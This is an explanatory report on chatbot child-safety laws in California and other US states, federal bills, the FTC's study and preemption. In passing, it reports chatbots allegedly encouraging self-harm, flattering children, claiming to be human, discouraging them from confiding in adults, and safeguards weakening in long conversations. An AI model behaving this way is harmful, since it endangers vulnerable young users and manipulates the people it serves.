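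The safety plan requires an operator to assess the risks to children before releasing any new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The operator must also document what it has done to reduce those risks, publish a child safety policy and take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards a child. These include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be human, using excessive flattery and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. The "reasonable measures" standard makes the plan very different from AB 1064, because an operator that has taken proper precautions does not break the law each time its chatbot behaves in one of these ways.

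The duty to alert parents is weaker than news coverage has made it sound. Lecher reported that an operator must alert parents if its chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but under the text, the duty begins only when the operator decides that there is a "credible and imminent threat". The operator can then either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. If it chooses the crisis line, it need not tell the parents at that stage.

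The duty becomes firmer once harm has occurred. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant messages for at least three years. The law preserves parents' existing right to request a child's data but creates no new right to see the messages, so it only partly addresses Garcia's complaint that Character.AI withheld her son's last messages as trade secrets.

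Independent auditors must check whether operators comply, and the lead auditor must certify the result under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain an audit report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026). Parents comparing two chatbots will therefore be unable to read the audits. The June version of the bill would have required operators to send every report to the attorney general and let approved researchers study anonymised data from the reports.

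Certain public prosecutors can sue to enforce the law. So can a child who has suffered actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf. Padilla's office says these private suits cover crisis referrals, notices to parents, default settings and harmful outputs. A family apparently could not sue just because an operator neglected its risk assessment.

SB 1119 at least partly addresses all five allegations in the table that SB 243 does not cover. Its rules on romance and obscenity also apply to written role-play. It requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is a regulated medical device.

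SB 1119 was one of 13 bills on children and technology that Newsom signed that day. It does not ban teenagers from using chatbots. A separate social media law, AB 1709, requires platforms either to remove "addictive" features, such as endless scrolling and autoplaying videos, for users under 16 or to keep those users off the platform.

### How far the Raine case shaped the second law

Three rules in SB 1119 correspond to allegations in the Raines' complaint. The bill restricts flattery, requires memory to be off by default and requires measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child who wants to confide in an adult. These similarities are better evidence of influence than a name, which legislators can add to a finished bill.

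Some of these rules may have come from AB 1064, which also dealt with excessive agreement and with chatbots that discourage a child from seeking help. Bauer-Kahan had introduced that bill months before the Raines sued, although she amended it heavily ten days after they did. Garcia had also complained about memory and approval. A second bill might well have contained much the same list even if the Raines had not sued.

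One exception in the rules on memory points more directly to ChatGPT. An operator may leave memory on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective controls against "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". Its examples include limits on conversations with many turns. OpenAI had admitted on the day the Raines sued that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. AB 1064's list of prohibited conduct had no similar provision. The wording may have come from the Raines' allegations, OpenAI's work on the ballot measure or later research, but OpenAI's admission had made the problem widely known.

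The case also seems to have changed which products legislators had in mind. In 2025 the Assembly's analysts contrasted "general-use models such as ChatGPT" with companion apps such as Character.AI. A year later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that general-purpose models "can also be companion chatbots". Its analysis lists eight cases of alleged harm involving teenagers or young adults, six linked to ChatGPT and two to Character.AI. It also describes the safety measures of Google, Meta, Snap and xAI, and the letter 42 attorneys general sent to the industry in December 2025.

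Legislators drew most of their examples from lawsuits against two companies, but treated them as signs of a problem with the whole type of product. This is evidence against the idea that people who blame one company overlook its rivals. The episode also fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows, because AB 1064 and the abandoned ballot measure had left legislators with solutions they could reuse.

### OpenAI's support and the objections

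OpenAI said that SB 1119 "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The company had good reasons to prefer the bill to the alternatives. Under AB 1064, it could have lost its teenage users, while SB 1119 lets it keep them under conditions that competitors must also meet. OpenAI already had parental controls and age prediction by the time Newsom signed the bill, whereas a small company would have to build or buy much of this.

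SB 1119 still constrains OpenAI. It makes the restrictions the default, whereas OpenAI's own parental controls were optional, and it exposes the company to audits and a new kind of lawsuit. Adam's parents, who had no reason to favour the company, called the law "a serious and much needed step forward".

The July analysis lists objections from both sides. The business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce considered the duties too prescriptive and burdensome, and TechNet objected that they overlapped with SB 243. The American Innovators Network argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. Children Now and Encode supported the bill but wanted it strengthened, while the Children's Advocacy Institute and Oakland Privacy would support it only if it was amended.

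Legislators changed the bill again after those comments, mostly in the industry's favour. The June version would have required an operator to notify a linked parent by default within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm. The final law has a higher threshold and offers the crisis line as an alternative. It is stricter on push notifications, which must be off by default at all times rather than restricted only at certain hours, as in the June version.

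The Electronic Frontier Foundation urged Newsom to veto AB 1709, the social media law, arguing that it would cut young people off from essential information. Lecher reported that the chatbot measure had broader support.

Users known to be minors may have fewer specific protections under California's chatbot laws in the first half of 2027 than they had in 2026. SB 1119 deletes the duties that SB 243 imposes when an operator knows a user is a minor, including the three-hour reminders and the limits on sexual content. Neither the text nor the official summary gives a delayed date for the deletion, so under California's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027. The crisis protocol for children, the time limits and the rules on harmful outputs do not start until 1 July.

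## Which chatbots the state laws cover and which they exempt

Most operators offer the same chatbot throughout the United States, so how far the response extends beyond California depends on how many other states passed laws and which products those laws cover. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By the summer, ten states had joined California and New York in enacting chatbot laws.

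### How many states have a companion-chatbot law

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with companion chatbot laws as of 1 September 2026. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were already in force. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027, at least four of them on 1 January.

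Other totals differ mainly because legislatures kept passing bills. In early May, DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) called Connecticut's law the seventh of its kind. When Connecticut's governor signed it, Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* named eight other states with such laws, including Georgia and Nebraska, which DLA Piper had left out. Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026) counted eleven in June, when Hawaii's bill was still awaiting its governor's signature.

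Some lists also include other kinds of chatbot law. In February, KSJD's *AI chatbots operating in Colorado would have to take steps* (2026) mentioned Maine alongside California and New York. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot, but Tobey and colleagues do not count that law among the twelve. They also mention at least eight laws, in states such as Illinois, Nevada and Utah, that apply only to chatbots offering mental-health care or claiming to offer it. Including those would make the total much larger.

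California enacted its second chatbot law on 10 September, and New York enacted its ban on "unsafe" features on 28 October. Both were already among the twelve states, so these laws made the rules stricter but did not add to that number.

### What other states added

All twelve laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is not human and to have a protocol for referring suicidal users to help. Most also protect minors from sexual content and from techniques that prolong use. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) describes California's first law as the most limited of three early laws and Washington's as the most prescriptive.

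Washington and Oregon enacted their laws in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Washington's law requires hourly reminders to minors that the chatbot is not human, compared with every three hours under SB 243. It also lists eight manipulative techniques that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, such as simulating loneliness when a child wants to stop talking or encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents.

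Laws in at least four states also address what happens when a user remains in crisis after a first referral, which SB 243 does not. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require procedures for escalating the response to repeated or severe signs of crisis, according to Tobey and colleagues. Oregon also requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide how the chatbot should intervene again. Connecticut requires a further referral "consistent with clinical best practices and expertise".

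New York changed its approach the most. Its first law, in force since November 2025, gave minors no extra protections. The second prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks to anyone under 18. Levy's examples include suggesting that the chatbot is a real person with emotions, flattering the user and encouraging secrecy. Operators must also check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which must not rely on government identification, and then delete the age data, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

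Governor Kathy Hochul said there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human*). At the signing she read from a letter by a Californian mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. LaCasse does not name the boy or the company, though the details match Adam Raine's case. If the letter came from his mother, a death that his parents blame on OpenAI helped justify a rule for every companion chatbot operator in New York.

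Justine Gluck, an analyst at Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined. For example, a tutoring chatbot that congratulates a pupil on a good essay is being encouraging but may also be flattering, and its operator cannot easily predict where a court would draw the line between the two.

### The words that decide coverage

Colorado's law has one of the broadest definitions. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), says the act covers publicly accessible AI that "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction". Eichen and Leong put Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska in the same group. None of the four states' definitions requires a chatbot to act as a companion or keep information about its users, so a general homework helper could qualify even if it stores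 nothing about a pupil after the conversation ends.

The meaning of "primarily" is still open to dispute. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT's main function is to write, calculate and find information, and that conversation is only how people ask it to do these things. That would be hard to defend because ChatGPT answers almost everything in conversational prose, but a company might well try it if it faced large penalties.

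Washington, like most of the twelve, covers only systems that can maintain a relationship. Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) applies to AI that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Because the system only has to be "able" to sustain a relationship, an assistant with a memory may meet this definition whether or not its operator intended users to befriend it. Unlike Washington's definition, California's also requires that the chatbot be capable of meeting a user's "social needs".

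An earlier draft in Washington was narrower. According to the Washington State Legislature's *SHB 2225*, its criteria were retaining information from past conversations, asking unprompted personal or emotional questions, and sustaining a dialogue about matters personal to the user. New York's first law uses much the same criteria. An assistant that remembers its users but never asks about their feelings unprompted could fall outside such a definition, even if users regularly confide in it. Washington's legislators dropped the criteria before passing the bill.

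This wider wording worried some lawyers. According to a LexBlog post, Washington's lawmakers certainly meant to regulate companion chatbots, but their definition could arguably cover many other chatbots in common use.

### Connecticut's abandoned test

Lawyers have called Connecticut's law the strictest of all, largely because of wording that the law does not contain. The law firm DLA Piper quoted a ban on offering a minor a companion chatbot if it was "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy. It also quoted a definition covering any AI model that simulates human conversation. The firm warned that together these might amount to a ban on chatbots for minors, because developers cannot reliably prevent a language model from producing particular outputs.

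The enacted text, Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), contains neither provision. It defines an AI companion in almost the same words as Washington's law. An operator may offer one to a minor if it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed behaviour. The law firm probably quoted an earlier version, since a Senate amendment from the Connecticut General Assembly replaced the entire bill and already had the relationship definition. Tobey and colleagues, of the same firm, still described the old test in September.

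The abandoned test resembled the one in California's AB 1064, which Newsom had vetoed for fear that it would shut minors out. Under the enacted test, an operator can keep its young users if its precautions meet industry standards.

That could be easy to meet if courts take "industry standards" to mean what most companies currently do. An operator could then defend a weak safeguard by showing that its rivals' safeguards are no better. But several organisations, including the Better Business Bureau and Common Sense Media, are developing voluntary standards for chatbots. A court could treat one of these as the benchmark, which would give it legal force in Connecticut.

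### Five products under three laws

A product's coverage depends on the exceptions as much as on the definition. The table applies the laws of Washington, Colorado and Connecticut to five imaginary products:

- a stand-alone app that offers a virtual friend;
- a general-purpose assistant that remembers its users;
- an AI character inside a social network;
- a video-game character;
- an airline's customer-service bot.

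This section takes Colorado's exceptions from the House version of 20 April (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2026) and a change that a Senate committee adopted on 5 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment*). The full Senate passed four more amendments on 8 May, so the exceptions in the signed act may differ.

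| Product | Washington | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| General-purpose assistant with memory | Probably covered, as it is "able to sustain a relationship" | Probably covered, depending on the meaning of "primarily" | Probably covered, for the same reason as in Washington |
| Character inside a social network | Covered | Covered: the exception for built-in features leaves out social media | Covered |
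| Game character | Exempt if it keeps to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex | Exempt if it keeps to the game | Exempt on the same conditions as in Washington |
| Customer-service bot | Exempt unless it builds a relationship and provokes emotional responses | Exempt if customer service is its main purpose | Exempt if the business uses it only for permitted purposes and does not market it as a companion |

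The three laws use different definitions but lead to the same results for ordinary versions of these products. All three probably cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, the subject of most of the recent lawsuits over deaths.

The laws differ in how they treat a bot that behaves unusually. Suppose the airline's bot remembers that a passenger was flying to a funeral and asks her weeks later how she is coping. In Washington the bot could lose its exemption, which depends on how it behaves. In Connecticut the airline could keep the exemption if it used the bot only for customer service and never marketed it as a companion. Colorado's exception depends on the bot's main design purpose, which would not have changed. Such bots may become common. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, expects companies' text and voice agents to develop simulated empathy and adaptive personalities.

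A game character that discusses self-harm as part of the plot would lose its exemption in Washington and Connecticut but could keep it in Colorado. Colorado's definition probably covers an assistant with no memory, but Washington's and Connecticut's may not, because it is hard for an assistant to sustain a relationship with a user without remembering them.

The House version of Colorado's bill exempted assistants built into phones and other devices only if they could not produce sexual content or "maintain" dialogue related to suicide or self-harm. The Senate committee replaced "maintain" with "encourage". Under the amended wording, a phone assistant could hold a long conversation about suicide and remain exempt, as long as it could not encourage such dialogue. The amendment includes no explanation for the change. One innocent reason might be that an assistant has to say something about suicide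 to refer a user to a crisis line.

### Which users count as minors

A law's rules for children may not protect every child who uses a chatbot the law covers. Washington's rules apply if the operator knows that a user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. If the operator of a general-audience chatbot never asks users their age, it may therefore have to give a 15-year-old only the protections required for adults.

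Connecticut's rules apply when the operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. A user who mentions a maths test and a tenth-grade teacher gives the operator some reason to believe this. Colorado goes further by requiring operators to estimate users' ages with commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods. Georgia also requires this, but Tobey and colleagues note that its duty is only proportional to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features.

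### Who shaped the exceptions

In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* identified bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska that closely resembled Oregon's new law but were more favourable to companies. All but the Georgia bill exempted chatbots inside another service. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, in some cases leaving enforcement entirely to the attorney general, and limited when an operator had to treat a user as a child.

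The exception for built-in chatbots could have greatly benefited Google and Meta, which offer AI inside products that people already use. OpenAI and Character.AI had less to gain because their chatbots are mostly separate products. A law with this exception could have covered the two companies that families had blamed most often while exempting some of their largest competitors.

Google publicly supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about the exceptions or Google's role. In September, McQue reported for the public broadcaster NPR that technology companies were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products (*How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, 2026).

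The Tech Oversight Project told Transformer that lobbyists were following a familiar method, supplying complete bills and using other groups to make it look as if there was local support. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He said Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers.

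Similar wording does not by itself prove that a company wrote a bill, because legislators often copy one another. Connecticut's list of manipulative techniques has the same eight items as Washington's, in the same order and often in the same words, though it restricts companies rather than exempting them. Campaigners also supply legislators with text, such as the complete model bill in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which reuses language from existing laws and proposals. More than 70 organisations endorsed it, according to Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*. The better evidence of Google's influence is that the same favourable exception appeared in bill after bill and that Google publicly backed three of them.

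By 1 September, five of the six states, all but Arizona, had chatbot laws, but legislators had changed some of the terms the companies wanted. Tobey and colleagues report that Hawaii's law is the only one of the twelve without exceptions for business chatbots or other narrow functions.

In Colorado, the House version of 20 April listed eleven exceptions, none of which exempted built-in chatbots in general. The Senate committee then added a twelfth for features inside other software. It applies only to features not designed to simulate companionship or encourage emotional dependence, and it expressly excludes features of social media platforms. Meta therefore cannot use it for characters inside Instagram. Google might be able to use it for a writing assistant inside its email service, but probably not for Gemini's own app.

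Sean Camacho, who led the Colorado bill in the House, told KSJD that the sponsors had worked with technology companies to find rules the companies could reasonably implement without changing their operations in the rest of the country. After the final vote, he said that "every AI chatbot doing business in this state" would have basic safeguards, according to a press release from the advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026). That was an overstatement, because the bill has exceptions for customer service, games, school tools and theme-park characters.

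### Arguments for and against narrow coverage

Many chatbots are unlikely to harm anyone in the way the lawsuits describe. A theme park's pirate chatbot that answers questions about queues does not need a suicide protocol, and a child who asks it for directions gains little from learning that it is software. Writing a protocol, checking ages and filing annual reports could cost a small business more than its chatbot is worth.

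A law with a broad definition can also be hard to obey if its terms are vague. Reason Foundation's comments, *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), supported protecting minors but asked for objective requirements based on specific product features. An operator that does not know whether a law applies may withdraw a useful service to be safe. Some lonely people would then lose a companion chatbot, which Washington's legislators acknowledged may offer "accessible emotional support".

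Bagchi gave Transformer another reason for limiting the rules on children. A company can confirm that a user is a minor only by intruding on privacy, Bagchi said, so a strict rule could push companies to verify everyone's age or collect more data on how people behave. California's second law lets operators avoid this by giving every user the protections meant for children, but those include a two-hour daily limit, which adults may not welcome.

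The main argument against exceptions is that the danger depends on the conversation rather than the kind of product. Adam Raine began by asking ChatGPT about geometry. In Liao's test, Grok, a general-purpose assistant, did about as badly as the companion apps. Common Sense Media found that Google's AI search features, which are not marketed as companions, missed signs that a child was in crisis.

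Exceptions that depend on a chatbot's marketing or intended purpose are especially weak, because a company can call its chatbot a productivity tool without changing any of its replies. Washington's exception for games is harder to abuse, because the character must be unable to discuss mental health or subjects unrelated to the game, and a regulator can test those limits by talking to it. But language models are hard to confine to one subject, so a developer acting in good faith might still lose the exemption when a determined player leads a character off topic.

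Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, objected to the bills that Transformer examined, fearing that weak laws would leave legislators feeling that "they did their job" while children remained unprotected. This resembles the claim that punishing one company reduces pressure for reform, except that here a general rule would reduce it. The evidence so far is mixed. California and New York both returned within about a year to strengthen their first laws, but they had unusually active sponsors, and the nine laws due in 2027 are too recent to show whether other states will do the same.

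### From a rogue company to a rogue category

A law that applies to every company can still single out one kind of product. Legislators who avoid treating Character.AI as uniquely reckless may instead treat companion chatbots as uniquely dangerous. That would repeat the same mistake on a larger scale, by assuming that everything outside the category is safe. A company could escape the law by moving a feature into a product the law doesn't cover, much as a teenager can move from a restricted app to an unrestricted one.

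Most of the state laws seem to define chatbots broadly enough to cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, even though lawyers and journalists call them companion-chatbot laws. Several legislatures could have limited their laws to products sold as friends or partners, but instead based their definitions on what a chatbot does or can do.

The laws are less likely to cover AI search features. Washington's and Connecticut's definitions probably exclude a search engine that answers each question separately, because it does not sustain a relationship. In Colorado, Google could argue that its search feature primarily retrieves information, or that it falls under the exception for features inside other software. A child in distress who types the same message into a chatbot and an AI search engine may therefore have legal protection only when using the chatbot.

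The laws also place responsibility on operators rather than companies that only supply models. Eichen and Leong explain that whoever makes a chatbot available to the public must comply, regardless of whose language model it runs on. Connecticut's law expressly exempts a company that provides a model to another business, to the extent that it does not solely determine how the model reaches users. OpenAI would have to comply for ChatGPT, but ordinarily not for a companion app that another company built on one of its models.

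This is reasonable for faults that an operator can correct, such as a missing crisis referral or a badly written system prompt. But when Mock and colleagues added careful instructions to 18 chatbots, the models still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. A small operator that rents a model probably cannot fix that fault, but the law holds it responsible. It can switch suppliers, add its own filter or stop serving minors. The developer could retrain the model for every app that uses it, but Connecticut's companion rules don't require it to do so unless it also offers a covered chatbot.

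## Responses by the US federal government and other countries

Congress could replace the state chatbot laws with one national rule, or set a national minimum and let states go further. By 5 December 2026 it had apparently done neither. Federal action on companion chatbots consisted mainly of a study of seven companies and of many bills, one of which had passed the House of Representatives.

### The Federal Trade Commission's study

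On 11 September 2025, 16 days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent questions to six businesses: Alphabet, Character.AI, Meta (and its subsidiary Instagram), OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC (2025) asked how they make money from keeping users engaged, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked whether they enforce their own age limits and what they do with personal information from users' conversations.

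The agency relied on section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a study without having a particular violation in mind. The study reaches further than a lawsuit because it includes companies, such as Snap, that bereaved parents had not sued over a chatbot. But most of the industry did not receive orders, including Luka, whose companion app Replika was the subject of a 67-page complaint to the FTC. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) includes that complaint among its cases against companion apps.

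No single case prompted the study. Melissa Holyoak, one of the three commissioners who voted for it, cited reports that companion chatbots had alarming conversations with young users and that employees had warned companies against releasing the chatbots without enough protection.

The FTC had published no findings by June 2026, when its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and that he expected a report "sometime next year". Such studies usually take about five years, and he said the agency had picked only a few companies so that this one would not be out of date by the time it was published. Ferguson hopes the report will give legislators something better than anecdotes, and it could, because the companies hold test results and usage records that outside researchers cannot see. But most of the state chatbot laws take effect in 2027, so the report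 will probably come too late to influence their first versions.

Ferguson also wanted the study to come before any lawsuits over chatbots. "I don't want to learn about the market through enforcement," he said, though he praised Florida's attorney general for suing OpenAI.

### How an investigation differs from a rule

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation began in the summer and concerns the risks of advanced AI models more generally. Anthropic was not part of the companion-chatbot study.

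A subpoena, like a 6(b) order, forces a company to hand over information, but the agency uses it to look for violations of existing law. It may find none and close the case, or it may sue or settle. A judgment or settlement would bind only that company, whereas a rule would apply to its competitors too. The FTC can write rules against unfair or deceptive practices, but the procedure is slow and requires evidence that a practice is widespread. Ferguson told MLex that he preferred to apply the agency's established powers to chatbots.

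If the FTC wins a contested administrative case against one company and orders it to stop a practice, the agency can notify other companies of the decision and seek penalties from those that knowingly continue the practice. Most FTC cases end in a settlement, which doesn't have this effect, so a company that settles early may protect its competitors as well as itself.

### The Senate hearing of September 2025

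Five days after the FTC announced its study, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Megan Garcia, from Adam Raine's father, Matthew, and from a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe. Each blamed either Character.AI or OpenAI for what had happened to their child.

The senators responded with proposals for the whole industry. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called for companies to test chatbots before release and suggested that the law treat AI as a product. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, wanted victims to be able to sue.

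A family with the right to sue may still not get into court. The Texas mother told the senators that Character.AI had tried to force her claim into private arbitration, where its terms of service limited its liability to $100. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Hawley and Richard Durbin introduced a bill in November 2026 against such arbitration agreements in cases where a child was harmed online. They presented it at a hearing about the gaming platform Roblox, but the ban could also help families who sue chatbot companies.

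### The bills that followed

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks after the 2025 hearing, and it eventually had 19 cosponsors from both parties. It is the strictest of the main bills. It would ban companion chatbots for minors, require all chatbots to verify users' ages and let prosecutors charge companies for harming children, according to Medill (2026), a student news service in Washington. Chatbots would also have to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional licence.

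The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026 as bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Senator Hawley's office. Character.AI had settled with Garcia and the other families almost four months earlier, but this had not ended the committee's interest.

The ban's scope depends on its definition of a companion. The original text in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), which the committee later replaced, applied to chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. That might include a general-purpose assistant with a warm manner. An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *CHAT Act* (2025), covered only systems whose "primary purpose" was such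 interaction, which would probably exclude ChatGPT.

Civil-liberties and privacy groups have criticized the GUARD Act's language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill would also burden adults. Its original text would have frozen every existing account until the owner proved their age, and entering a birth date would not have been enough.

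The CHATBOT Act, from the Republican Ted Cruz and three other senators, would let minors keep using chatbots under their parents' supervision. Children under 13 would need a family account, and teenagers would need a parent's consent to open their own. The strictest settings would apply by default. In a summary of the original bill, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) justified limits on time and memory by citing the risk of "chatbot drift" in long conversations. OpenAI had admitted much the same weakness in ChatGPT, but the limits would apply to every chatbot the bill covers.

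| Bill | What it would require | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Age verification; no companion chatbots for minors; criminal penalties | Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 30 April 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Family accounts, parental consent, protective defaults and crisis referrals | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | No advertising to minors in chatbots; limits on keeping and using their conversations | Senate Commerce Committee approved it on 5 August 2026 |
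| SAFE BOTs Act, part of the KIDS Act | Disclosure to minors that the chatbot is AI, crisis-line details and a break reminder after three hours | House passed it on 29 June 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Child-safety, privacy and parental-control duties for chatbot providers | Senators introduced it in June 2026 |
| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards; no encouragement of self-harm or romantic interaction with children | Senators introduced it in July 2026 |

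The Commerce Committee changed its bills before advancing them. During debate on the Youth AI Privacy Act, Cruz argued that parents should be able to let a chatbot remember more, for example to help a child learn a language. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, replied that unlimited memory was dangerous for children, according to *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026). The committee also removed the bill's private right of action, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

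The House has gone furthest, but with the weakest rules. It voted 267 to 117 to pass the KIDS Act, a package of more than a dozen measures on children's online safety. The chatbot section sets the same three-hour interval for break reminders as California's SB 243 and requires companies to have policies on threats of violence, sexual exploitation, and drugs and gambling. It would not ban companion chatbots for minors. Bernard (2026) noted in *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children’s Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* that observers thought the package had little chance in the Senate.

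None of these bills is known to have reached a vote of the full Senate by 5 December 2026. In mid-November, senators were hoping to use the annual defence bill to pass a separate measure on platforms that help people sexually exploit children. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but it will have to go through committee again.

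### Preemption and the executive order

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also forbid states from regulating a subject at all. A federal minimum, or "floor", leaves stricter state laws in place, while a "ceiling" overrides them. Washington State, for example, requires chatbots to remind minors every hour that they are not human. If Congress required a reminder every three hours, Washington could keep its hourly rule if the federal requirement were a floor, but operators could ignore the state rule if it were a ceiling.

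The first version of the KIDS Act would have overridden state laws on the same subjects. The version that passed the House leaves in place state laws that are more protective. It also omits any general preemption of state AI laws, which Politico called a major priority for Silicon Valley.

Companies' main argument for preemption is the cost of following different rules in different states. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that differing state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children much. A small operator might struggle to comply with a dozen statutes. But if Congress replaced strict state laws with a weak federal one, companies would save money while children lost protection. In 2026, the House's chatbot rules were weaker than California's.

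In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to discourage such laws without waiting for Congress. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

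A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so Trump also asked advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The order's child safety exception applied only to this bill, which was not to override lawful state rules that protect children. The lawsuits and funding conditions had no such exception, so on paper a state with a chatbot law could still face either.

The administration asked Congress not to preempt state rules that protect children from harmful chatbot conversations, according to MultiState. A March 2026 White House framework endorsed parental controls and protections for minors against sexual and self-harm content, PYMNTS reported.

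The exception did not settle the argument in Congress. In June, Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) described White House factions that disagreed about how many state AI laws a deal should override. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with preemption of state AI laws. Tying such measures together could delay the chatbot bills, even though few senators object to protecting children, because each side can hold back a popular measure to get its way on preemption.

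### Did the exception let chatbot laws pass?

MultiState reports that pressure for preemption discouraged other state AI bills in 2026 while chatbot bills moved ahead. On this view, legislators concentrated on chatbots because Trump had left that subject open to the states. This plausibly explains Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, where Republicans control the legislature and could pass a chatbot law without defying a Republican president. In February 2026 the White House opposed a broader Utah bill that would have made large AI developers publish plans for public safety and child protection, and the bill failed.

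The exception cannot explain the first laws, because New York and California enacted theirs months before Trump signed the order. The Democratic legislatures of Washington, Oregon and Connecticut had little reason to seek his approval. The exception also did not guarantee that a Republican state would pass a law. In early 2026 Florida's Senate passed limits on minors' use of companion chatbots, but the House, whose leaders preferred to leave AI policy to the federal government, did not take them up.

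Chatbot bills had other advantages. Parents could testify about children who had died, and Google publicly supported several of the bills. Mandatory crisis referrals cost companies less than many of the duties in broader AI bills. Public concern about children may have produced both the state laws and the exception. During the Senate's 2025 debate, months before the order, supporters of a moratorium had already offered to exempt child-safety laws to win votes.

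The contrast with "other AI bills" may also be smaller than it seems, because most of the states that considered chatbot bills in early 2026 had not enacted one by the summer either. Testing the claim would require comparing how often chatbot bills and other AI bills passed in the same states before and after December 2025. The exception probably made chatbot laws easier to pass in some Republican states, but the deaths and lawsuits better explain why legislators wanted them.

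### Italy, Australia, China and Britain

In February 2023, long before the American lawsuits, Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data through its companion chatbot, Replika. The order was prompted by press reports and tests suggesting that the app was giving children unsuitable replies, rather than by a death. In 2025 the authority fined Luka €5 million, partly for inadequate age checks, as Mills notes.

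The fine applies only to Luka, but the authority imposed it under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which covers every company that handles Europeans' personal data, so rivals had reason to check their own age controls. The regulation is of limited use here because it governs the use of data and has no specific rule on what a chatbot should say to a suicidal child.

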